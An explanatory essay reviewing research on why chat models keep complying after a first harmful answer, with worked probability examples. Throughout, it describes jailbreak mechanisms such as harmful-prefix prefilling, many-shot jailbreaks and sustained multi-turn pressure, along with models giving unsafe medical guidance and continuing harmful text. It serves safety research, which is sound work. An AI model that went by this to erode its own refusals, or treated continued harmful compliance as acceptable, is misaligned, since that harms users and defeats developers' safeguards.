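# Why language models keep complying after a first harmful answer: text continuation or inference about the self

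## What happens after a language model's first harmful answer, and how it has been explained

A large language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these models and train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This training is less reliable in long conversations than on a single question, and an assistant that has given one harmful answer is often more likely to give another in the same conversation.

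People do something similar. In what psychologists call the abstinence violation effect, someone who breaks a vow of abstinence blames a lasting personal failing and goes on to relapse. Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on why the model's behaviour changes. The model may simply be continuing text that now contains harmful material. Or it may be inferring from the conversation what kind of assistant is speaking, or what kind of assistant it is itself. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a chat model produces text, and a more precise description of the effect than "one harmful answer leads to another".

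### How a chat model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the sequence, and the model then runs again on the longer sequence. An answer of 300 words takes several hundred such rounds. If *c* is the text so far and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

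P(*y* | *c*) = p(*y*₁ | *c*) × p(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Every token the model produces thus becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

A conversation is one long sequence of this kind. The software joins the messages into a single transcript, called the context, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the model continues the transcript from the last marker. When the user replies, the software adds the reply to the end and the model works from the whole transcript again. (Engineers store intermediate results to save time, but the calculation still draws on everything in the context.) The model's earlier answers therefore influence it only as part of this text. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change when it gives a harmful answer, so an ordinary model starts a new conversation with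 no trace of the old one. Some products are an exception because they copy notes from past conversations into the context of new ones.

The parameters come from two phases of training, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts books, articles, computer code and forum discussions well. The resulting base model can already serve as a crude assistant, because if the input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, a helpful reply is a likely continuation. In post-training, developers run the model on such dialogues and adjust its parameters to make the replies they want more probable and the others less so. Refusal is largely a product of this phase. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", which post-training has made likely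 but not certain after a harmful request. The same model may therefore refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next.

### Persistence within an answer and across turns

Once a model has started to comply with a harmful request, it tends to finish the response. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to sustain the kind of response already begun. Under their formal definition, for any small number ε there is a position in the text after which the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, and measured the probability that two base models of the Llama family assigned to each successive token. For refusals and harmful responses alike, the probability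 rose sharply over the opening positions and then levelled off at around one half. That is far below what the formal definition requires, and Lyu and colleagues claim only a soft version of the property, but it is high for one exact token in ordinary prose, where many other wordings would also work.

Persistence across turns is harder to explain than persistence within a single response. The harmful answer has ended, the user has written a new message, and a marker has opened a new assistant turn, which the model could begin with "Sorry". If safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, it should have the most effect here. An explanation has to show why the earlier harmful answer nevertheless makes the model more likely to comply again.

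In a conversation, the *breach* is the first answer that breaks a rule the model normally keeps. *Post-breach compliance* is the probability of a rule-breaking answer to a given request after a breach, minus the probability of one to the same request from the same user without a breach. The two conversations should otherwise be identical, so that any difference is due to the breach.

The result of a comparison with "no breach" can depend on what takes the breach's place. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) illustrates this, although none of its experiments involved a breach. They used 60 fairly mild questions that called for a negative verdict on some class of institutions, and varied only what came before each question. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when the request came first, 10.8% after it had answered a harmless factual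 question, and 65.8% after it had refused a larger version of the same request. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 24.7%, 0.7% and 1.7%. A harmless opening exchange lowered compliance on all nine models tested, while an earlier refusal raised it on some and lowered it on others.

Suppose, with an invented number, that Opus 5 complied with these requests 50% of the time after a breach. That would be 21 points higher than its rate on a cold request, 39 points higher than after a harmless exchange, and 16 points lower than after a refusal. A figure for the effect therefore means little unless the comparison is known. A harmless exchange of similar length is probably the best single comparison, because it holds constant the fact that a conversation has taken place. But a refusal is what usually happens when a breach does not, so a careful experiment would report both.

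### Why the raw correlation proves little

Most conversations outside the laboratory are not matched in this way. Those that include a harmful answer tend to have more persistent users and requests that are harder for the model to recognise as harmful. Either would make another harmful answer more likely, even if the first had no effect.

The distortion can be large. For example, a model might comply 90% of the time on one subject and 10% of the time on another, with half of all conversations on each subject and no answer influencing the next. Then 82% of conversations with a harmful first answer would have a harmful second one, compared with 18% of the rest. This 64-point gap comes entirely from the mixture of subjects, and post-breach compliance is zero.

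Real data show the same kind of mixture. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 three-turn scenarios that they wrote. In each scenario, a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so no user pressed harder because an earlier attempt had worked. The second answer was unsafe in 88.8% of cases after an unsafe first answer and in 53.7% after a safe one, a gap of 35 percentage points.

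Some of that gap reflects which models gave the unsafe first answers. Llama 4 Maverick alone gave 275 of the 1,054, and it was also among the models most likely to give an unsafe second answer after a safe first one. A rough correction based on Jamil and Schmitt's counts for each model, which compares each model only with itself and weights the models by their number of unsafe first answers, reduces the gap to about 29 points. All eight models show a gap, ranging from 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41 in Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe second answers most of the time, whether or not its first answer was safe.

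The difficulty of the scenarios is harder to remove. On complicated sexually transmitted infections, 43% of first answers were unsafe, against 9% on fever in infants. Among conversations in which the first answer was safe, unsafe guidance followed later in 68% of those about infections and 54% of those about infants. The subject with more first breaches therefore also had more unsafe answers without one, as in the invented example, and nobody can tell from these data how much of the 29 points would remain after adjusting for difficulty. Jamil and Schmitt note that a condition with a fixed first answer would have better isolated the effect of the follow-up questions. Unsafe answers also did not always persist, since 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second answer returned to a safe one on the third turn.

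Models become more likely to give unsafe answers as an adversarial conversation gets longer. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim, and an automated classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Across the three models and two harmful aims, 85% to 100% of first answers were safe. At a depth of 11 messages, counting both sides, 38% to 61% were safe, and at a depth of 101, 15% to 44% were.

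This is good evidence that safety erodes under sustained pressure, but weak evidence that earlier breaches cause later ones. Salmani and Lewis say their design does not separate the effect of earlier answers from that of user pressure, repetition or length. By the fiftieth answer, the transcript contains many more breaches than at the start, but also many more demands. The published rates are also averages over all conversations at a given depth, not comparisons between conversations with and without an earlier breach. In the longer runs, the classifier judged a growing share of the simulated user's messages to be safe, yet the assistant's answers kept getting worse. This suggests that the history matters, since the latest message alone cannot explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis warn that a user may pursue the old aim indirectly through harmless-looking messages, and the history contains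 the user's earlier demands as well as the assistant's earlier concessions.

The length of a conversation seems unlikely to explain by itself why models keep complying. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that in long dialogues that were not attacks, models refused unsafe queries more often as the conversation went on.

### Isolating the effect of the breach

Researchers can isolate the effect of a model's earlier answers by setting the history by hand. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this for ordinary mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named a word at every turn, and asked for the running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on, which might have been due to the longer transcript or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained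 a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at the hundredth turn was still somewhat below its starting level, a decline due to length. Raising the share of errors lowered accuracy at that turn further. Sinha and colleagues also report that earlier mistakes did not affect models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

A wrong sum breaks no rule, so further work is needed to show whether the result holds for harmful answers. The same design can be used to test this. An experimenter can put a harmful answer into one copy of a conversation and a harmless one into another, then send both the same request. The drawback is that the inserted answer may be one the model would never have written. Researchers call text the model generated itself *on-policy*. If the model handles such text differently from text that others placed in its context, an experiment with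 inserted answers may miss part of the effect.

A second method uses the chance variation between a model's answers and needs no forged text. An experimenter can send one borderline request a thousand times, sort the runs by whether the model gave a harmful answer, and send the same follow-up in every run. Because everything before the first answer is identical, neither the user nor the request can explain a difference in the second. Jamil and Schmitt's data can't be used for this comparison because they ran each scenario only once per model and, where the provider allowed it, with the randomness switched off. The method works only for requests that the model sometimes grants and sometimes refuses, and the first answers being compared will differ in length and detail as well as in harmfulness.

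There is no reason to expect the same effect in every model, whatever the method. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a ready-made record of harmful actions and a neutral instruction to choose the next step. Several leading models chose a harmful step in none of the 100 scenarios, while others did so in up to 76%. He did not test a harmless record under the same instruction, so the high rates may partly reflect the scenarios themselves. The zeros are easier to interpret, because they show that the harmful record did not raise the rate for those models. However, they were measured with actions described in the user's message, not with answers in the assistant's own turns.

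### Three explanations and the point on which they differ

Where post-breach compliance does occur, three accounts compete to explain it.

On the *continuation account*, compliance rises because the model extends the wording, format and topic of the text so far, without representing who is speaking. If a request earlier in the transcript received detailed help, the model is more likely to give detailed help with the next request of the same kind.

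According to the *character-inference account*, the model infers from the conversation what kind of assistant is speaking and predicts what that assistant would say next. The first harmful answer is evidence that the assistant is not very scrupulous. This idea fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which a chat model simulates a character whose traits largely explain its answers.

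On the *own-act account*, the model treats its earlier answers as its own acts and draws conclusions about itself from them. It should therefore respond differently to its own harmful answer than to the same words from another assistant.

All three accounts accept that a language model predicts the next token, so this fact doesn't support the continuation account over the others, though people sometimes argue that it does. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that has to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. One model might have memorised the answer, and another might carry out the multiplication. Both would be predicting the next token and would put a high probability on the digits 9716, but they would give different answers for a product that neither had seen in training. The three accounts disagree about the computation that sets a model's probabilities, and "predicts the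 next token" describes only the model's output.

For the character-inference account that computation can be written down. Let *k* stand for a kind of assistant and *c* for the conversation so far. The chance of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful | *c*) = Σₖ P(*k* | *c*) × P(harmful | *k*, *c*).

An example with invented numbers shows how a single harmful answer can have a large effect when such answers are rare. Suppose a scrupulous assistant complies with harmful requests 2% of the time and a pliant one 80% of the time, and the model initially assigns a 95% probability to the speaker being scrupulous and 5% to the speaker being pliant. The chance of a harmful first answer is then about 6%. If one occurs, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the speaker is pliant to 68%, and the chance of a harmful second answer rises to 55%, even though each kind of assistant still complies at the same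 rate.

However, anyone can write a model's output in this form, whatever happens inside the model. The character-inference account is the claim that an internal state represents the kind of assistant that is speaking, that the first harmful answer changes this state, and that the changed state makes the next harmful answer more likely. The own-act account is the same claim about a state that represents the model itself. On the continuation account, the harmful text influences the next answer without any such state, or with one that has no effect on the result. It could also be that part of the increase in harmful answers depends on a representation of the speaker and part does not.

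A model that begins a response by complying usually continues to comply. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the text already written, while Marks and colleagues say that the model infers from the opening that the Assistant is complying and writes what a complying Assistant would write. Both explanations fit the same token probabilities, so repeating the observation across turns, on more models or in longer conversations, would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary who appears to be speaking while keeping the harmful text the same, or change the model's internal state directly while leaving the text alone.

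## The case that the model is only continuing the text

A base model continues the text it is given, whether that is half a recipe or half a quarrel. On the continuation account, a model that keeps complying after a first harmful answer is doing the same thing with a transcript that contains that answer. The account relies on two processes. Within a response, the words already written make more of the same kind likely, and safety training has done little to change this. Across turns, the model copies the pattern of earlier exchanges. The account's main attraction is that both processes also operate where nothing moral is at issue, so it explains a breach and its aftermath using only processes that language models need anyway.

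### Why a response keeps its direction

Lyu and colleagues found autoregressive consistency in base models, before any safety training. Their strict definition of it suits computer code better than prose, because a programming language's grammar allows few ways to continue. But even in prose, once a model starts refusing, it keeps refusing, just as it continues a harmful answer once it has started one.

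*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly the opening words of a response can affect the rest. The researchers gave two base models 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced a harmful response to 68.6% of them. When the researchers began the response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had been trained to refuse, but both had been trained on a great deal of human text, in which people who begin by apologising and declining seldom go on to help. The chat versions, which had been through safety training, showed the reverse effect. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

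A model can keep complying without a strong pull towards harm. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer there is a fixed chance *q* that the model turns back to a refusal. The answer then survives *n* tokens with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 300 tokens, this probability is 0.74 if *q* is 0.1% and 0.05 if *q* is 1%. Both values of *q* are invented, and in a real model the chance would vary from token to token, but the example shows how safety training could stop most harmful answers of this length by raising a small chance of turning back at each token to a slightly larger one.

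### Why safety training changes mainly the opening

Qi and colleagues gave the name "shallow safety alignment" to training that leaves the chance of turning back low everywhere except at the start. Their evidence came from comparing chat models with the base models underneath. The chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions. Next they took finished harmful answers and calculated, at each token, how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

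D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)],

which sums over every possible next token *y* and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Deep inside a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting nearly what the base model would have predicted.

One proposed explanation is that training rarely shows models how to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for a chat assistant do not write ones that begin explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. The other common method, reinforcement learning, scores responses that the model produces itself. Once the model opens almost every response to a harmful request with a refusal, there are hardly any partly written harmful answers to score, so training does little to correct the tokens that come later in them.

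Lyu and colleagues find a further reason in the mathematics of training, which applies even where the examples are complete refusals:

1. For each possible next token the model calculates a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Training on a refusal raises the score of each token in it, with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the token already has.
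3. At the opening, a base model may give the refusal a probability of 0.02, and the force is then 0.98. Once "I'm sorry, but I" is in place, the next word may already have a probability of 0.95, which leaves a force of 0.05. (These figures are illustrative.)
4. A training step therefore changes the opening a good deal and the later tokens very little.
5. Because the later predictions have hardly moved, the model is still confident there at the next step, and the same imbalance recurs.

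The proof makes the last two points precise. If the base model gives every late token a probability above 1 − ε, late tokens contribute at most on the order of √ε to each training step, and after a fixed number of sufficiently small steps the model stays close to the base model at late positions. The result holds for both ordinary imitation of refusals and a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

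However, Lyu and colleagues measured late-token probabilities of around one half, not close to one. The force on a late token is then still 0.5, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. With ε that large, the bound in the proof does not rule anything out. A looser version of the explanation may still hold, since an average of one half could combine many nearly certain tokens with others where several wordings would do, and training on the latter would teach the model phrasing more than safety. But the theorem would then describe an idealised case, and something else must contribute to the actual concentration on early tokens.

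*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looks for that help in the structure of the training objective. The objective sums one term per token, and each early token is part of the context for all later terms. Parameters that affect early tokens therefore receive corrections from many terms, while corrections for late tokens pass through longer chains of calculation and become diluted. All three explanations could be partly right, and all fit the continuation account because none refers to who is speaking. The missing-examples explanation is the easiest to test because developers can supply the examples.

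### What recovery training has changed

Qi and colleagues built training examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They report that models trained on these examples often withstood common attacks better. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same method for one component of their system in *SafeThinker*. They began Llama-3-8B-Instruct's response with 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer, and the original model then produced harmful content in 81.5%, 78.8% and 68.5% of cases, respectively. A copy trained to recover, using 256 harmful instructions along with ordinary ones, produced harmful content in 0.6% of cases at all three lengths.

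The retrained copy also predicts one token at a time from the text so far, but it breaks off harmful answers, so the tendency to finish them is not inherent in next-token prediction. In the original model, forty tokens of harmful text led to fewer harmful completions than ten, where a simple theory of momentum would predict more. Qi and colleagues had found the opposite trend in older models.

Recovery training generalises imperfectly, though. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. The chat version of Llama-2-7B, further trained on ordinary refusals, failed to return to a refusal in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the length of the added piece. After training to recover from harmful openings, it failed in 18% to 34%. After training on interruptions in the middle of a refusal, it failed in 3% to 6%. They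 counted a failure whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so some of these continuations may have been harmless. The failure rate of 77% to 86% is good evidence for the continuation account, because the transcript already showed the assistant refusing, sometimes at length, yet a few dozen tokens of contrary text usually outweighed that. Marks and colleagues, however, would say that a compliant passage changes what the model infers about the Assistant.

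Recovery training also works less well when the harmful beginning is long. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer beginnings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens, models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time on average, and models without it almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the deeply aligned models, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. They conclude that recovery training makes models fail later in the response but doesn't prevent the failure.

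The more recent *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision on whether to refuse, and only then a reply. Safety training changed these models' predictions throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, but changed them little after it. When the experimenters replaced the decision with its opposite, the reply became more or less safe accordingly. The reply therefore still depends on the text immediately before it, but training had also made the reply itself more robust.

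### Copying from earlier in the conversation

Momentum within a response can't explain a second harmful answer, because the first response has ended. The second process in the continuation account is copying, and researchers have identified some of the components that carry it out.

An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the place where the model is predicting the next one. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" on its first page, for example, "Okafor" becomes more likely after the next "Dr". This takes two heads in succession. The first attaches to every token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, looks for a record that matches the current token and copies the token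 that record is attached to. Researchers at Anthropic, who named these heads, had strong evidence that induction heads are responsible for copying in small models and more indirect evidence for large ones. They also found heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would let a model pick up a pattern such as an English word followed by its French translation.

Copying helps a model learn a task from a few examples in its context, an ability known as in-context learning. It also carries mistakes forward. Researchers use the term "snowballing hallucinations" for cases where a model states something false and then adds further falsehoods that fit it. Sinha and colleagues cite this pattern as related to their own finding that errors in a running total led to more errors on later turns.

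Their experiment is especially useful for the continuation account because of how they scored it. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying an early mistake forward did not lower the score. The model made new mistakes on new sums because its history contained old ones. This is close to what happens when a model that has answered one harmful request goes on to answer a different one, but here the task involves no promises or moral judgment.

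Larger models were no better protected against errors in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at the hundredth turn when their history was error-free, but their accuracy still fell as the experimenters added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models both learn from examples and repeat their own errors because they produce the most likely completion of the context, and that larger models do this better. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully remove the effect. Deleting earlier turns reduced it, as we would expect if the earlier text caused the effect.

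The exception was models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models less inclined to continue the context and more inclined to get the task right, or that the effect may have disappeared because the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns. Sinha and colleagues also found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. In a conversation about a harmful topic, the second request often builds on the first answer, so a model would have less opportunity to ignore that answer.

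Reasoning does not always break the pattern. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the context of ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last with a limited amount of reasoning. The wrong answer appeared either as the assistant's earlier response or as a suggestion from the user. Performance dropped by as much as 38% on mathematics tasks and 40% on coding tasks. In three smaller models, raising the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. Models also tended to repeat a valid solution after seeing one, and offered fewer alternatives. Training on conversations with deliberately inserted mistakes improved results by 43% to 60% over the same training without the mistakes, much as training on half-finished harmful answers had taught models to recover from them.

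Nam and colleagues show that text in the context pulls the model's later answers towards it. The user's words have this effect as well as the assistant's, which seems to favour plain copying, since the user's mistake reveals nothing about the assistant's character. But models also tend to agree with users for other reasons, and many of the failures in the study consist of repeating a wrong answer to the same question. A second harmful answer usually has different content from the first, so the arithmetic experiment is a closer parallel to a breach.

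*Contextual Drag* (2026) tests more directly whether a model's judgement of a text controls the text's influence. It gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and looked only at attempts in which the model had explicitly and correctly judged the draft wrong. The draft's structure still generally influenced the new attempt. The effect on accuracy varied. Some Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without any draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse. In at least some models, then, a text can influence what follows even after the model has rejected it. If the same is true of harmful answers, an assistant could condemn its earlier answer and still produce another like it.

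However, none of this rules out that the models represent a speaker. Sinha and colleagues compare the growing error rate to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. A model could infer from ten wrong sums that the assistant in the transcript is bad at sums, and so predict an eleventh wrong answer. The work on errors means that we can explain the pattern without a moral self-image, guilt or a lowered opinion of oneself. But incompetence is also a character trait, so the model could still be modelling a character.

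### The problem of the new turn

The two halves of the continuation account are hard to reconcile. Shallow safety training should have its greatest effect at the start of every response, including the one after a breach. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time when it comes first should refuse it just as often after a breach. The model may have continued the harmful answer for 300 tokens because it was very unlikely to switch to a refusal at any one of them, but a refusal is no longer so unlikely when a new turn begins.

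Evidence from Zhang and colleagues makes this problem worse. When they interrupted harmful responses by inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant turn, then let the model generate a few more tokens, refusals returned. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but with the marker it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. Most of the well-aligned open models also exceeded 95%. In Llama 3.1, the inserted sequence begins by closing the previous turn, so the context contains a truncated harmful assistant message followed by the start of a new assistant message. The context after a breach is the same, except that it has a user message between the two.

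The same models refused nearly all of these requests when asked outright. A refusal rate above 95% after the marker therefore leaves room for only a few points of post-breach compliance. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations at the marker, and it separated harmful from harmless responses with an accuracy above 99.5%. The two became easier to tell apart as the harmful text grew longer. On this evidence, a breach gives the model more information with which to refuse at the start of the next turn. (The classifier shows that the information is present at the marker. Whether the model acts on it is a further question, and in some less well-aligned models the marker restored refusals less reliably although the classifier still worked.)

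This result may not generalise far. The harmful text came from another model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. The requests were plainly harmful ones from standard tests, and refusal was so close to certain that a moderate push towards compliance might not show. And a harmful answer cut off mid-sentence differs from one that the assistant completed and the user accepted. Still, anyone who explains persistence across turns by shallow alignment alone has to explain why a new marker restores refusal in these experiments but not in a conversation.

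Defenders of the continuation account can reply that the model copies the opening of its earlier answer. Every assistant turn begins with the same marker. An induction head at the marker would find its previous occurrence and raise the probability of the words that followed it, such as "Certainly, here is". Copying only these few words could be enough, because shallow training places the refusal in the first few tokens, and once an answer has begun with compliance, the model can continue from there. Shallow alignment would then explain both why refusal should return at a new turn and why so little copying is needed to prevent it.

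If copying the opening words were the whole mechanism, a harmless helpful answer would raise later compliance as much as a harmful one. Answering "Certainly" to a question about the boiling point of water, for example, should make the assistant more compliant later. In Jordan's experiments, described earlier, a harmless first exchange instead lowered compliance on all nine models. Copying also predicts that one refusal makes another more likely, but Opus 5 complied with a request more than twice as often after refusing a larger one as it did with no earlier exchange. These experiments test the predictions only loosely, since the requests were mild and the second was a scaled-down version of the one just refused. But they do show that copying the opening words is not the dominant influence at the start of a turn in these models.

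A more flexible version of the reply is that the model matches the new request with earlier requests of the same kind and copies the kind of response they received. A question about boiling water does not match a harmful request, so a harmless exchange should not raise compliance. The arithmetic results support the idea that models can copy a type of response and not just a string of words. This version does not explain the result for refusals in Opus 5, which would require some other process that overrides the copying.

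This version also partly erodes the distinction between the continuation account and its rival. Two harmful requests may have no vocabulary, format or topic in common. To treat them as the same kind, the model must represent what they share, which is roughly that an assistant would normally refuse them. It must also have registered that such a request received help earlier in the conversation. "Requests like this get answered here" and "this assistant answers requests like this" describe nearly the same pattern, but the first attributes it to the conversation and the second to the assistant. Who gave the earlier answer should matter only if the pattern belongs to the assistant.

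Turn-level copying is therefore a plausible explanation of why a model keeps complying after a first harmful answer when the second request closely resembles the first, but it is less plausible the more the requests differ. Work on errors supports it directly, but the evidence for harmful answers is only indirect. Developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests and have done much less to stop one wrong sum from following another, so the same amount of copying may have a large effect on sums and none on harmful answers. The leading models that chose no harmful step after the record of harmful actions in Rodríguez Salgado's study may be an example of copying having no effect.

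### Where post-trained models depart from plain continuation

Marks and colleagues report that a post-trained model outside a dialogue behaves like a base model in most respects, but with an exception that a strict version of the account does not predict. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue markers, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued with several lines of file data instead of a poem. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for producing a biological weapon, also outside a dialogue, it changed the subject every time. They say that post-trained models in general are extremely resistant to continuing certain very harmful texts of this kind.

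This is also hard for shallow alignment to explain. There was no assistant turn, so there was no opening where a trained refusal could take effect, and the most likely continuation of a list is its next item. Training must have changed the model's predictions at places other than the start of a response, at least for the most dangerous content. A defender of the continuation account can accept this. Perhaps post-training acts like a filter that makes certain content improbable wherever it might occur, without the model inferring who is speaking, and the model continues all other text as before.

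A second observation is harder to explain this way. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. One was an easy question about dice, which was among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had most preferred in earlier tests. The other was to write a program for poisoning a city's water, which was among those it had least preferred. The message broke off just before the result of the toss. Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads", which led to the dice question, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, which paired five preferred tasks with five dispreferred ones and swapped which side of the coin led to which task, the model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model from which Sonnet 4.5 was made typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

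Neither "heads" nor "tails" is harmful, and the words appeared in the user's message, where post-training does not normally teach the model what to write. A pure predictor of text should have given the two words equal probability. Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations. The model as a whole may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, including other speakers' words, while the model remains essentially a simulator of characters. They don't think the observations give much reason to favor one of these explanations over the others.

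A more modest explanation, also compatible with the continuation account, is that post-training lowered the probability of words closely associated with harmful content. The message tied "tails" to the poisoning task a few lines earlier, and that association might be enough to make the word less likely, with no preference involved. If so, among the five dispreferred tasks, the effect should be strong for those that contain dangerous material and weak for any that are only tedious or unpleasant. If the bias followed the model's preferences equally closely in both cases, a filter on harmful content could not explain it.

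## The case that the model infers what kind of assistant is speaking

How a text continues depends on who is writing it. A crime novelist and a cookery writer would continue "The knife lay on the kitchen table" differently, so a program can predict the next words better if it infers which of them is writing. On the character-inference account, a chat model makes the same kind of inference about the assistant in its transcript. If that assistant has already given a harmful answer, the model infers that it is the kind of assistant that gives harmful answers and writes its next turn accordingly.

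If the model infers what kind of assistant is speaking, that would explain why complying with a harmful request on one subject might lead it to comply on another, which plain copying seemed least able to explain. An assistant that grants one forbidden request might well grant a very different one.

### From simulated authors to the Assistant

The idea is older than the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues credit two works from 2022, Jacob Andreas's work on language models as models of agents and the essay "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer janus, with the observation that predicting human text requires some model of the people in it. They illustrate this with a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending,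 the model has to keep track of the fact that David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it.

The essay by janus gave simulator theory its name. In this theory the model is like an engine that can run many characters without being any of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chat assistants as playing roles in 2023, and in 2025 nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, wrote about the Assistant character in "the void". The Assistant is an odd role because, as the essay *llms roleplay characters* points out, the first proper chatbot had no training data about the persona it was supposed to play, only fictional robots that behaved quite differently. Later models have had plenty of text about AI assistants to learn from.

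According to the persona selection model, pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas, meaning a range of possible characters with a probability for each. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant, making the characters who would have given that answer more probable and the rest less so. The result is still a distribution, and the conversation can narrow it further.

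Marks and colleagues apply this to many-shot jailbreaks, in which an attacker fills the context with examples of an assistant complying before making a harmful request. They regard the examples as "overwhelming evidence" that the Assistant complies with all requests. A first harmful answer would be a small amount of the same evidence. They also argue that once a response begins compliantly, "the LLM will impute that the Assistant is most likely complying".

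Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues offer comes from training, not from conversations. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated settings. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would have written the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. Copying explains little here, since the bird names and the number of states have nothing in common except that a nineteenth-century writer would have used both. But because training changes a model's parameters and a conversation does not, the results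 make it plausible that a model infers a character from an act without showing that one answer in the context is enough to make it do so.

Philosophers disagree about what a persona is. *Fictionalism about Personas* sets out three views: the model has the persona's mental states, it simulates the persona, or it generates the persona as a fictional character. The paper defends the third. The character-inference account does not depend on which view is right, since the internal state it relies on could fit any of them.

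### How far one breach should move the prediction

In the formula given earlier for this account, the chance of a harmful answer is an average over possible characters, weighted by the probability of each. The next example, also with invented figures, again has two characters, but the complying kind is much rarer. A complying assistant grants a harmful request with probability 0.9, and a refusing assistant does so with probability 0.02. After post-training, the odds of a complying assistant against a refusing one are 1 to 99. Before any breach, the predicted chance of compliance is therefore 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%.

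A harmful answer is 45 times as likely to come from the complying assistant (0.9 ÷ 0.02). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that figure each time one appears:

| Breaches so far | Odds of complying against refusing assistant | Probability of complying assistant | Chance that the next answer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 45 : 99 | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 2,025 : 99 | 95% | 86% |
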